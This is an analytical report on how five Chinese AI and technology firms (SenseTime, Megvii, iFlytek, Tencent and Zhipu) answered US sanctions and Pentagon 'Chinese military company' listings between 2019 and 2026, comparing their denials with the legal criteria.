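# How SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Tencent and Zhipu have answered US allegations of military ties

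## The US lists and what each accuses the companies of

Since October 2019, the US government has placed five Chinese technology companies on at least one of three official lists, and each company has publicly objected. SenseTime and Megvii develop software that recognises faces and other content in images. iFlytek specialises in speech recognition. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a very large games business. Zhipu, a Beijing company, builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

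The US government has listed the companies for different reasons. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in 2019 over repression in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs. The Treasury listed SenseTime and Megvii in 2021 over surveillance technology. Only the listings from 2024 onward concern China's armed forces, and some of those use a legal definition of "military company" that is much broader than most readers would expect.

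### The PLA and military-civil fusion

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. US officials worry about military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and defence industry so that each can use the other's technology. Few of them suggest that companies like Tencent belong to the PLA. The Chinese leadership made fusion a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and local governments carry it out through funding programmes, joint projects and industrial zones. In Shanghai's Jiading Industrial Zone, an industry alliance exists to help firms cooperate with the military in fields that include integrated circuits and electric vehicles.

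President Trump set out Washington's reading of the policy in Executive Order 13959, which he signed in November 2020. He described China's "large, ostensibly private economy" as key to the development of its military and intelligence services. If that is right, a company can be useful to the PLA without signing a contract with it, and rules that cover only arms makers will miss it. The policy is a statement of what the Chinese state wants from its companies, and does not show that a particular company has complied.

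### Who decides, and what follows

Suppliers need a licence to send goods and technology covered by US export rules to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury controls the list, and can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The standard for listing is well short of proof, since the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Listing makes it harder for a company to get American chips, software and equipment, but does not itself stop Americans from buying its products or shares.

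The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs this list, added SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). They were among 28 organisations added together: 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies. The bureau wrote that the police bodies were engaging in activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were enabling such activities. It described all 28 as "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance. It gave this one reason for the whole group, without saying what each company had supplied or to whom, and did not cite the PLA. Most licence applications for the group face a presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for a few categories such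 as certain medical products.

The accusation against Zhipu is different, but the legal test is the same. The committee listed Zhipu and nine associated companies in a rule published on 16 January 2025 in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, because they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. All exports to them that fall under the rules need a licence, again with a presumption of denial. The committee named no contract, research project or PLA unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), quoted Under Secretary Alan Estevez on "consequences for supporting the PRC's military modernization" but gave no further facts about Zhipu.

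The Treasury keeps the NS-CMIC List of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies". Trump's 2020 order was aimed at American money flowing to the Chinese military, but President Biden amended it in June 2021 with Executive Order 14032, which added surveillance technology. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Divesting from Communist China's Military Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would tie the Treasury's list to the Pentagon's, recounts Biden's finding that surveillance technology which helps "facilitate repression or serious human rights abuse" is itself an unusual and extraordinary threat. Despite the list's name, the Treasury can therefore list a company for operating in China's surveillance technology sector without alleging any work for the armed forces. It listed SenseTime and Megvii on that ground in December 2021. Americans may not buy or sell a listed company's publicly traded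 securities, but they may still buy its products.

The 1260H List is the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" operating directly or indirectly in the United States. Congress created it in section 1260H of a defence law for the 2021 fiscal year and told the Secretary of Defense to publish it every year through 2030. The Deputy Secretary made the recent decisions about which companies belong on it. At first, being listed mainly damaged a company's reputation. The law firm Morgan Lewis advised in *DOD's Expanding List of Chinese Military Companies* (2025) that Americans could generally keep doing business with listed companies.

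Congress has since attached more consequences to a 1260H listing. According to another law firm's alert, WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend procurement contracts with a listed company, or with one under its control, from 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027, the ban extends to goods and services that include those of a listed company, with an exception for components. The Pentagon also may not contract with companies whose lobbyists work for a listed company. The president must report to Congress on whether companies on the 1260H List also belong on the Treasury's list, which would add a securities ban to the procurement bans.

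### The designations and the official reasons

| Company | List | Date | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | Entity List | 9 October 2019 | Human rights abuses against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang (one reason for all 28 organisations) |
| Megvii | Entity List | 9 October 2019 | The same |
| iFlytek | Entity List | 9 October 2019 | The same |
| SenseTime | NS-CMIC List | December 2021 | Surveillance technology |
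| Megvii | NS-CMIC List | December 2021 | Surveillance technology |
| Megvii | 1260H List | January 2024, by press accounts; off the list in January 2025 | No company-specific reason in the published list |
| SenseTime | 1260H List | 7 January 2025 | None at the time. June 2026: indirect affiliation with a state-assets commission, and affiliation with the industry ministry |
| Tencent | 1260H List | 7 January 2025 | None at the time. June 2026: indirect affiliation with the PLA |
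| Zhipu | Entity List | 16 January 2025 | Advancing China's military modernisation through AI research |

Megvii's Pentagon listing is the least documented. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, digital ID firms land on DoD's list* reports that the Pentagon added Megvii in 2024 alongside Yitu, another Chinese facial recognition company, and removed Megvii in the next update.

The Pentagon did not publish its reasons for listing companies in 2024 and 2025. In the January 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025), the department stated that the companies "qualify" and listed their names. DLA Piper's client note *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) confirms that explanations for each company first appeared in 2026, initially in a February version that the department withdrew almost at once. The companies therefore had no published grounds to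 answer when they made their first objections, which Soo (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Chinese tech giants Tencent, CATL and others protest US listings*.

### What makes a "Chinese military company"

To fall into the category, a company must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export, which almost any business does. It must also meet at least one of two other conditions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted both in their original form in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025).

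The ownership criterion covers companies that the PLA or another organisation under the Central Military Commission directly or indirectly owns or controls. It also covers companies that act as agents of such a body or on its behalf, officially or unofficially.

The other limb covers a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", meaning roughly the businesses and institutes with the capacity to develop and make military equipment. In the original text a company is a contributor if it does any of the following:

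- knowingly receives help from the Chinese government or the Communist Party through science and technology programmes of the military-industrial planning apparatus
- has an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which can include research partnerships and projects
- receives assistance, operational direction or policy guidance from SASTIND, the state agency for defence science and industry
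- counts as a "defense enterprise" under the definition of the State Council, China's cabinet
- resides in or has an affiliation with a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, or receives government help through one
- holds a Chinese military production licence
- advertises on Chinese platforms for buying military equipment
- belongs to "any other entities the Secretary determines is appropriate"

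Some of these, like a military production licence, are close to what most people would call a military tie. Others, like links to MIIT, are much further from it. MIIT is the civilian ministry that regulates telecoms and much of the electronics and software business, so a large Chinese technology company could hardly avoid dealing with it. The last item is a catch-all with no specific criteria.

An amendment of 23 December 2024 widened the ownership test. Under the new text, as quoted in the House bill, affiliation is enough; the original required ownership, control or agency. The list of bodies also grew and now includes the police, border control, the Ministry of State Security, MIIT, SASTIND and SASAC, the commission that holds the state's shares in large state-owned companies. The citations in the June 2026 list show that a company can now also count as a contributor through affiliation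 with SASAC, SASTIND, the Ministry of State Security or the PLA, as well as with MIIT. They also show that the Pentagon treats the "Little Giant" label, which the Chinese state gives to promising specialised firms, as a form of knowing assistance. None of the 2026 entries relies on a catch-all provision.

Going by the dates, the amended wording applied to the January 2025 listings of Tencent and SenseTime, because it had become law fifteen days before the notice appeared. But the notice doesn't confirm this. In it, the department cited the 2021 law without mentioning an amendment, and it can make its decisions well before publishing them. In an earlier case, it signed the decision memorandum in November 2023 and released the list at the end of January 2024. There is no such doubt by June 2026, when the department cites section 1260H "as amended".

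The difference matters most for Tencent. The Pentagon's stated ground for listing it is indirect affiliation with the PLA, which the original text could cover only through its catch-all. SenseTime's affiliation with MIIT would have counted under either version, while its affiliation with SASAC counts only under the new one.

The Pentagon can list a company that has no PLA contract, as it did with Hesai, a Shanghai maker of lidar, the laser sensors that let self-driving cars map their surroundings. It relisted Hesai in October 2024 under the original wording, and the court upheld that decision in July 2025. The court accepted that Hesai was a contributor because it had built, or planned to build, development centres in two industrial zones that promote military-civil fusion. The department also had to show a contribution to the defence industrial base. The judge held that a product with "substantial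 military application" is enough to show this, even if the PLA neither buys nor uses that company's version of it.

### The list as of June 2026

The Pentagon released the latest version of its Section 1260H list on 8 June 2026. Cross (2026), in *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List*, counts 188 entities on it, after 65 additions and ten removals. SenseTime and Tencent remain on the list. Megvii did not return, and the Pentagon added neither iFlytek nor Zhipu. The update did not change the separate Commerce and Treasury designations.

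The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives only one reason for listing Tencent, that it is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA". It does not call Tencent a military-civil fusion contributor, and it does not explain what the affiliation consists of or through whom it runs. The notice lists SenseTime as indirectly affiliated with SASAC and as a military-civil fusion contributor because of its affiliation with MIIT. SenseTime's entry does not mention the PLA. The omission looks deliberate, or at least meaningful, because Yitu's entry in the same notice does allege an indirect affiliation with the PLA, as well as with SASTIND.

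A listed company can ask the department to reconsider. It must explain in detail, with evidence, why it should be removed, and it may argue either that the basis for the listing was insufficient or that the circumstances behind it no longer apply.

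## SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek on the surveillance charge, 2019 to 2021

None of the accusations that these three companies answered between 2019 and 2021 was about the PLA, so their silence about the armed forces is not suspicious in itself. But a denial from this period counts as a denial of military ties only if the company mentioned the military.

The Chinese government's position may also be part of the reason the companies' replies have so little to do with Xinjiang. On 8 October 2019, the day after the Commerce Department announced the listings, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "there are no human rights issues in Xinjiang", according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that surveyed the Chinese reaction. A company that discussed what the Xinjiang police did with its software would have risked contradicting its own government.

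### SenseTime's two statements

SenseTime's first reply was milder in English than in Chinese. In an English statement on its website dated 8 October, SenseTime (2019) said it was "deeply disappointed" and promised to work with the authorities "to fully understand and resolve the situation". The stronger version appeared in the Chinese press, where *Hikvision, iFlytek and Other Sanctioned Chinese Firms Protest US Trade Ban* (Lai and Lv, 2019) quotes the company as saying "We strongly oppose" the listing and calling on the US government to re-examine it.

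The English text contains no denial. SenseTime named some uses of its technology, including education, medical diagnosis, transport and "smart city", said that it obeyed the law wherever it operated, and added that it had been "actively developing" a code of ethics for AI. It did not mention Xinjiang or the police. It also did not mention that six months before the listing it had sold a 51% stake in Leon Technology, a surveillance firm based in Xinjiang, as Fortune (2021) later reported. Mentioning the sale might have helped SenseTime's case, but it would also have disclosed the stake.

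The Treasury made a more specific accusation on 10 December 2021. KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions* quotes the department as alleging that a subsidiary, Shenzhen SenseTime Technology, had developed facial recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". SenseTime replied on its website the next day.

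SenseTime's *Company Statement* (2021) called the accusations "unfounded" and said they reflected "a fundamental misperception of our Company". Unlike the English statement of 2019, this is a denial, but it does not restate the accusations it rejects. The wording could mean that SenseTime never built software to recognise ethnicity, that it built some but never sold it to the police, or that it sold some but does not accept that this made it complicit in repression.

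The company also said that it had complied with the applicable laws "in all material respects" where it does business. Lawyers use that phrase to leave room for minor breaches. More importantly, the Treasury had not accused SenseTime of breaking Chinese law. The Chinese state ran the surveillance in Xinjiang, so a company could do what the Treasury described and still follow every Chinese rule.

SenseTime then pointed to its AI Ethics Council, made up of internal and external experts, which it said "ensures that our business strictly adheres to recognized ethical principles and standards". The code of ethics that was in development in 2019 now existed, but the company named no council members, gave no example of a sale the council had stopped, and did not say whether the council had ever looked at ethnicity recognition.

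It also regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension". This claim about Washington's motives may well be partly right, but it has no bearing on whether the software existed.

SenseTime's statement did not describe any customers and left out the list of uses the company had given in its 2019 statement. It also did not mention the military, and it referred to the Treasury's list, whose full name includes "military-industrial complex", only by the initials NS-CMIC.

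### The delayed share sale and the revised prospectus

The Treasury designated SenseTime during the company's initial public offering in Hong Kong. SenseTime had published its prospectus on 7 December and expected to set the share price on the day of the designation. On 13 December SenseTime (2021) postponed the offering and said it would issue full refunds and publish a supplemental prospectus. According to *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors* (Lung and Li, 2021), the company reopened orders a week later with nine investors committed in advance, including a state-backed fund. Trading began on 30 December.

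SenseTime did address the military in the supplement, stating under the new risk factors in *Amendments to the Prospectus* (2021) that the group's products are meant for civilian and business purposes and "not for any military application". This is far more useful than the press statement of nine days earlier, but it covers only what the products are intended for. SenseTime did not say that it had no military customers, or that nobody had resold its software to one. In the next sentence, it warned that the Treasury might still add other companies in the group because of "political and other considerations".

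A prospectus is better evidence than a press statement because the people responsible for it can be held liable for its errors. SenseTime's directors accept full responsibility, together and individually, for the company's *Supplemental Prospectus* (2021). In the Shanghai listing papers that Megvii filed the same year, the company, its directors and its senior managers vouch that there are no false records, misleading statements or major omissions, and promise to compensate investors who lose money because of any. The guarantee against omissions matters because a company can leave whatever it likes out of a press release. SenseTime told investors that the information on its website, where it had posted its denial, was not part of the prospectus.

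Securities law protects investors, so companies may not have to disclose a contract too small to affect their share price. They also draft their risk warnings broadly to protect themselves, so a warning about misuse is not an admission that misuse has occurred.

SenseTime told investors much more about its customers than it did the readers of its press statements. In the original prospectus, under *Risk Factors*, the company said that "a substantial portion" of its business depended on sales to the public sector. It also conceded there that it could not guarantee its technology would not be "misused or applied in a way that is inconsistent with our intention". Its Smart City business brought in 28.6% of revenue in 2018 and 47.6% in the first half of 2021. Those figures show dependence on government, but they do not separate police work from, say, traffic management.

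The company had disclosed sales in Xinjiang as well. KrASIA reports from the prospectus that these peaked at 0.6% of revenue in 2019 and fell to nothing by the first half of 2021, and that SenseTime described them as "in compliance with PRC laws". The 2019 sales came to roughly 18 million yuan, based on SenseTime's research spending, which it gives both in yuan and as a share of revenue. Sales that small suggest the company did not depend on Xinjiang for its income. They don't settle the Treasury's accusation, which was about developing the software, because police anywhere in China could use a program that picks out Uyghurs.

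### Which SenseTime?

SenseTime also argued that US sanctions covered less of the company than people thought, first in the case of the Entity List. Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* reports that SenseTime, relying on an opinion from the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, told investors the 2019 listing covered only one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime. The Commerce Department did not publicly endorse this reading. Its spokesperson told Axios that officials continually review whether to add more parties, based partly on who is receiving controlled items. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) adds that it was unclear how much of the business the Beijing subsidiary controlled.

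The same law firm made a similar argument about the Treasury's list. The Treasury had named SenseTime Group Limited, a wholly owned subsidiary with no publicly traded shares. Its parent, SenseTime Group Inc., registered in the Cayman Islands, was selling the shares in Hong Kong. The lawyers concluded that Americans could still legally buy the parent's shares because the ban applies only to the securities of the company named. SenseTime excluded American investors from the share sale anyway, citing the "dynamic and evolving nature" of US rules.

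IPVM (2023), a publication that covers the surveillance industry, calls this a loophole, but the lawyers seem to have read the rule correctly. In January 2023 the index provider FTSE Russell, citing a letter from the Treasury, confirmed that US sanctions did not then prohibit American investors from holding SenseTime's shares, which rose by as much as 21% in a day. The letter did not settle whether the company's software identified Uyghurs.

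### Megvii's prospectuses and replies

Megvii applied to list its shares in Hong Kong on 25 August 2019, six weeks before the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List. The filing was therefore not a reply to the accusation, although the company knew one might be coming because reports since May had named it as a possible target.

Government work was central to Megvii's business. According to BloombergQuint's *Alibaba-Backed Startup Tests Investors’ Appetite for AI Security in Hong Kong*, 73% of Megvii's revenue in the first half of 2019 came from "city IoT solutions", products that help government agencies and other clients with public safety and traffic. Megvii usually reached these clients through system integrators, contractors that build its software into larger systems that they then sell. Caixin Global's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019) cites an industry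 expert who said nobody had found Megvii working directly with public security bodies.

That arrangement makes denials hard to assess. A company that sells through integrators can truthfully say it has no contract with a police force or an army unit, even if that customer's cameras run its software. Selling this way may also help explain a discrepancy in Megvii's customer figures. Bloomberg had reported that police in more than 260 cities used Megvii's technology and had made some 10,000 arrests with it, while the company disclosed city customers in only 112. AVCJ, which covers private equity in Asia, noticed the discrepancy and thought the filing had "tellingly downplayed" police uses.

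Megvii was more forthcoming about misuse. Quartz quotes it as saying its products were "structured to guard against weaponization and misuse of our technology", and that customers had to promise not to use them for illegal or inappropriate purposes, including infringing human rights. Dai reports in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI* that the company had also set up an ethics committee and a confidential channel for employees to report concerns. Like SenseTime after it, Megvii warned investors that these measures might not always work.

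The remark about weaponisation is the closest Megvii came in these years to discussing the military. It does not rule out military sales, because an army can put face recognition on a barracks gate without turning it into a weapon. Megvii did not say that it refused military customers.

After the Commerce Department acted, Megvii said in an emailed statement that there were "no grounds" for the listing, which reflected "a misunderstanding of our company and our technology". Fortune (2019) reports that the company said projects in Xinjiang provided around 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. This was the most useful reply any of the three companies gave that October, because it included a figure for Xinjiang. But Megvii did not say who the customers were or what they had bought, and that 1% is hard to reconcile with its other claim, quoted by Lai and Lv, that the US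 decision lacked "any factual basis".

Megvii had some reason to talk of a misunderstanding. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch said the company had supplied face recognition to an app that the authorities used to track people in Xinjiang. The group later withdrew the claim after finding that the Megvii code in the app did not work and that the company "seems not to have collaborated" in building it. But the Commerce Department never cited the app, so the correction does not show that the department's unpublished reasons were wrong.

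Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, called the human rights allegations against the company "ungrounded" and said its lawyers were discussing alternatives to the ban with the Commerce Department, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese face recognition firm Megvii denies report it is mulling delay*. Meanwhile, the Hong Kong exchange sent additional queries about the share sale, and Goldman Sachs said it was re-evaluating its role in the sale. Tudor-Ackroyd's *China’s Megvii kick-starts IPO on Shanghai’s Star Market* reports that Megvii let the application lapse in February 2020.

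Megvii made another attempt to go public in 2021, this time in Shanghai. Its draft prospectus, *首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2021), covers the Entity List under trade policy in the summary of major risks at the front. The passage gives the US reason for adding Megvii to the list as activities "contrary to US foreign policy interests". It does not mention human rights or Xinjiang, or protest the decision. Megvii told investors that its everyday sales would not suffer much but that it might have trouble buying foreign chips and servers.

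Neither that summary nor the headings of the exchange's 36 questions to Megvii mention military customers. Megvii's *关于旷视科技有限公司首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复* (2021) sets out the questions and answers. Some of the questions are about technology ethics, trade policy and the failed Hong Kong application. Others, such as the one on Megvii's main business and how it sells, are broad enough to cover military customers if the company had any.

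The exchange's reviewers passed the application in September 2021, three months before the Treasury designation. Megvii replied briefly to the designation on 17 December. Xu (2021), in *US Decision to Blacklist Megvii Is ‘Groundless,’ Won’t Affect Operations*, reports that the company called the decision "groundless" and said it strictly obeyed the law in the countries where it operated and made sure its technology had a positive effect on society. This time it gave no figure for Xinjiang. Gao, in *Alibaba-Backed AI startup Megvii revives IPO plans in Shanghai after setbacks*, writes that Megvii suspended the share sale process in March 2023 and that the exchange restarted it that July, 22 months after the review, with the company still waiting for approval to register the shares.

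### iFlytek

iFlytek's first replies were about whether the listing would hurt the company. It expected no significant effect on its daily operations and had prepared for the situation, Lai and Lv report, and only 0.01% of its revenue in 2018 had come from the United States. It also said that it would appeal to the relevant US government departments. An appeal implies that the company thought the decision was wrong, but it did not explain why.

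The chairman, Liu Qingfeng, took the same line more defiantly in a letter to employees dated 9 October 2019, which soon circulated widely online. He wrote that "no power can stop us", and cited the company's revenue growth and its ownership of its own technology. CSET, which summarises the letter, found that the listed companies generally played down the immediate damage to their business. Liu was reassuring people whose jobs and savings depended on iFlytek, and they probably didn't need him to address Xinjiang.

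Liu came closer to addressing the accusation a month later, when Reuters reporters spoke to him at a trade fair in Shanghai. *After U.S. blacklisting, iFlytek chief says firm will stick to law* (Goh, Sun and Ruwitch, 2019) reports him as saying that iFlytek had strong internal controls and would not infringe on user privacy or human rights. The people whose voices the police record are not iFlytek's users, so the privacy assurance does not obviously cover them. The human rights assurance does cover them, but it is a general promise about conduct, and the Commerce Department's accusation was about what iFlytek had already done. Liu did not say whether the company had supplied voice recognition to the police in Xinjiang.

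He also said that iFlytek would strictly follow international laws, and he counted the US listing as one of them. This was unusually compliant, given that the company had promised to appeal the listing. Neither he nor iFlytek mentioned work for the armed forces in these replies.

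## Tencent, Zhipu, SenseTime and Megvii on the military charge, 2024 to 2026

The accusations changed in January 2024, when the Pentagon put Megvii on its 1260H List of "Chinese military companies". It added Tencent and SenseTime a year later, and nine days after that the Commerce Department listed Zhipu for advancing China's military modernisation. The charge was now about the armed forces, so whether the companies mentioned the armed forces in their replies matters much more than it did in 2019. The Pentagon published no reasons before 2026, so until then Megvii, Tencent and SenseTime had little to deny beyond the label "Chinese military company".

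### Tencent's press statement and its filing

Tencent disputed the Pentagon's designation twice on 7 January 2025, once to reporters and once to its shareholders. It told the press that its inclusion was "clearly a mistake" and that it was "not a military company or supplier", according to Xinhua's *Chinese tech giants deny military ties, call Pentagon designations ‘mistakes’* (2025). In a longer version in CGTN's *Chinese companies refute U.S. defense department listing* (2025), Tencent adds that the listing has "no impact on our business operations" and that it will talk to the US authorities to clear up the misunderstanding.

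Tencent's press statement denies that it is a "military company" or a "supplier", and the second denial is more informative. If it is true, the PLA does not buy from Tencent, at least not directly and not now. Most readers will take "military company" to mean an arms maker or a firm the army owns, and few people suspected Tencent of being either. Neither denial covers the looser connections that Congress included in the legal definition. A company could be eligible for the list if it had a research project with MIIT, the industry ministry, and an office in a military-civil fusion zone, even if it sold nothing to any army.

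Tencent answered the charge in its *Voluntary Announcement* (2025) to the Hong Kong stock exchange, issued by order of the board over the name of its chairman, Ma Huateng. The company said it was "neither a Chinese military company nor a military-civil fusion contributor" to the defence industrial base. The second denial is strictly redundant, since a contributor is one kind of Chinese military company, but it makes clear that Tencent was using the terms as the law does and rejecting both routes onto the list.

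The filing therefore excludes much more than the press statement, except for sales to the PLA, which are not among the connections that the law lists. A company that sold the army ordinary office software could at least argue that it was still outside the legal definition and could honestly sign Tencent's filing, but it could not honestly call itself "not a supplier".

Tencent's denial in the filing is also a legal conclusion, and the company gave no facts to support it. Tencent did not say whether it had none of the listed connections, or had several but contributed nothing to the defence industrial base. Under the two-part test in the Hesai judgment, either would make its denial of being a contributor correct.

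It is unclear which version of the law Tencent had in mind. The wider definition, under which affiliation with the PLA is enough, had become law two weeks before the filing. When the Pentagon finally gave its reason in June 2026, it said Tencent was "indirectly affiliated with the PLA". If Tencent was denying that it met the new definition, it and the Pentagon contradict each other. If it was denying that it met the old one, both could be right, because a company can have a link to the PLA without the PLA owning or directing it. The press statement does not settle the question, since an affiliation might consist of, say, joint research with no sale involved.

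### The claim that business is unaffected

Tencent told its shareholders that the listing "relates only to U.S. defense procurement" and "does not affect the business of the Group". It added that the Pentagon's list is separate from the Treasury's, and that everyone except the Defense Department remained free to deal with the company and trade its shares. That was a fair summary of the law at the time. Tencent's Hong Kong shares still fell 7.3% that day, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech companies Tencent, CATL and others protest US listings*.

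Sales so far support the company's position, with no sign of serious damage from the listing. Tencent's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives revenue as 751.8 billion yuan, up 14% from the year before, with revenue from international games up 33%. Growth might have been higher without the listing. In the report's summary of significant risks, Tencent warns that geopolitical tension could bring export controls and investment restrictions, but it does not name the Pentagon list.

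The claim looked weaker by the summer of 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Tencent lose their Washington lobbyists as Pentagon rule takes effect* that Washington lobbying firms were dropping Tencent and Alibaba because the Pentagon could no longer give contracts to companies that used the same lobbyists. Tencent could have foreseen this, because the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) warned clients about the effect on lobbying two days after Tencent's filing. Losing a lobbyist does not mean losing customers, but it makes it harder to get off the list.

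Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that the Pentagon listed in June 2026, described the effects of the same designation very differently. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that the company told a US court it was losing backers in the United States and that the damage was significant. The two companies may have had different experiences, but neither account is neutral, since Alibaba needed to show harm to win relief in court and the other company needed to reassure investors while its shares were falling.

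### Tencent's attempts to get off the list

In the filing, Tencent promised to ask the Pentagon to reconsider, to hold discussions with it and, "if necessary", to sue. It was still seeking removal when the new list came out on 8 June 2026, O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD*. The Pentagon's withdrawal of the February version had given companies several months to press for changes, O'Keeffe notes, but Tencent remained on the list.

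Tencent's lobbyist John McEntee, a former senior official in Trump's White House, attacked the addition of carmakers such as BYD to the list, arguing that the same reasoning would make Ford and GM military companies. His argument has some merit as a complaint about a very broad law, but it has no bearing on whether Tencent has the PLA affiliation that the Pentagon alleges.

Tencent does not appear to have sued, and neither side seems to have announced a decision on reconsideration. *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) names Hesai, DJI, WuXi AppTec, Alibaba and the chipmaker CXMT, but not Tencent. Suing can work, as the Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec after a judge issued an injunction, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction*. Tencent may have decided that quiet talks were more promising, or that a lawsuit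 would draw more attention than the listing had. Not suing isn't an admission, but it means that no court has tested either Tencent's denial or the Pentagon's one-line reason.

### Zhipu's statement

Zhipu had more to answer than Tencent because the Commerce Department gave a vague but military reason for listing Zhipu. Zhipu replied on 15 January 2025, the day before the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces the statement in Chinese and English.

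Zhipu's denial is a single sentence, in which it says it strongly opposes the decision, "which lacks factual basis". In the statement, Zhipu mentions the US government's plan to restrict exports to it but not the allegation of military ties. The Chinese version also omits the allegation. SenseTime's 2019 reply, by contrast, was stronger in Chinese than in English.

Most of the rest is a company history. Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and began work on GLM, its family of language models, in 2020. It released the open-source GLM-130B in 2022, ChatGLM in 2023 and GLM-4 in 2024. It also sells access to its models through a platform and runs an assistant app, Zhipu Qingyan, which it says has helped tens of millions of users in China. This shows that Zhipu has a civilian business, which nobody had disputed, but a company with a civilian business can also have a military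 research contract.

The history does not name the business customers, and Zhipu's phrase "countless industries" does not rule out any customer. Because anyone can download open models, PLA researchers could build on GLM-130B without Zhipu selling them anything or knowing about it. Whether that would count as "advancing military modernisation" depends on what the Commerce Department meant by that phrase. In its defence, Zhipu could have said, for instance, that it had never worked with a military institute and could not control what strangers did with a published model.

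Zhipu was more specific about the effect on its business, saying the listing would not "materially affect" it because it had the core technology for large models from end to end. That claim leaves out the chips needed to train the models, and Zhipu could be in trouble if it cannot buy them, even if it writes all its own software. According to Geopolitechs, Commerce also gave Zhipu a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to some products made outside the United States with American technology.

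Zhipu ended by promising to follow "the highest safety standards" and the principles of fairness, transparency and sustainability. The safety promise had some basis, since in May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to publicly sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an international summit in Seoul. But a promise to build models safely does not cover who may use them.

### SenseTime's reply, and Megvii's apparent silence

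SenseTime's reply to its Pentagon listing in January 2025 was much like Zhipu's. ABC News quotes the company as saying that it "firmly" disagreed with the decision, that the decision had "no factual basis", and that there was "no material impact on our global operations". It promised to work with "the relevant stakeholders" and to protect its shareholders. Biometric Update reports that it called the listing "baseless".

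None of these passages mentions the military. This is odd, because SenseTime had told investors in its 2021 prospectus supplement that its products were not meant for any military application. Repeating that here would have been relevant and a better answer. Perhaps the company saw no point in giving details when the Pentagon had given no reasons. It may also have been reluctant to make a factual claim that someone could later check.

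The Pentagon cited affiliations with SASAC and MIIT in June 2026, which makes it harder to tell what SenseTime meant by "no factual basis". If SenseTime meant that it does no military work, it and the Pentagon's stated facts could both be right. If it meant that it has no such links to the state, the claim would be surprising and would need more than a sentence to support it. A state-backed fund was among the main investors in SenseTime's 2021 share sale, though the Pentagon has not said whether it had that investment in mind.

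Megvii does not appear to have replied publicly to its own Pentagon listing. The Pentagon released the list on 31 January 2024, and Federal Register (2024) names Megvii among the companies that "qualify". TRT World's *Chinese tech company lashes back at US claims* (2024) reports that Megvii was one of 17 companies added, but the only company it quotes in reply is Hesai, whose chief executive said its products were "for civilian use only". A commentary on Huanqiu, a Chinese state media site, criticises the Pentagon's procedure, complaining that it listed Megvii and several others without first contacting them or letting them defend themselves.

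In January 2025 the Pentagon announced in the Federal Register that Megvii and five other companies should come off the list, which is what Tencent has been asking for. *Experts* (Cheng, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, says the six no longer met the requirements for listing, but the notice gives no reason for any individual company. Megvii may have persuaded the department in private that the original evidence was poor, or its circumstances may have changed. Neither the listing nor the removal establishes whether Megvii has military ties.

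### What a stronger denial looks like

CATL, the world's largest maker of electric vehicle batteries, joined the list on the same day as Tencent. In a statement on its website, quoted by ABC News, it said it "has never engaged in any military-related business or activities". This is a much riskier claim than "no factual basis", because one old contract with the PLA would disprove the word "never". *CATL, Tencent, Other Firms Deny Alleged Military Ties* (Zhang, 2025) quotes the company as saying only that it "is not involved" in such activities, which would leave room for past work.

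Even under the stronger wording, CATL might not regard it as "military-related" if a carmaker put its batteries in vehicles that the army later bought. The statement also does not cover civilian links to the state like those the Pentagon cites against SenseTime. But no other company discussed here has made so broad a claim about its own conduct.

Other companies on the January 2025 list took one or the other of these approaches. Zhang reports that Quectel, which makes wireless modules, denied working with military entities. According to TechNode, CloudWalk, a facial recognition company that competes with SenseTime and Megvii, called its listing speculative and unsupported by evidence. CloudWalk's response was closer to SenseTime's.

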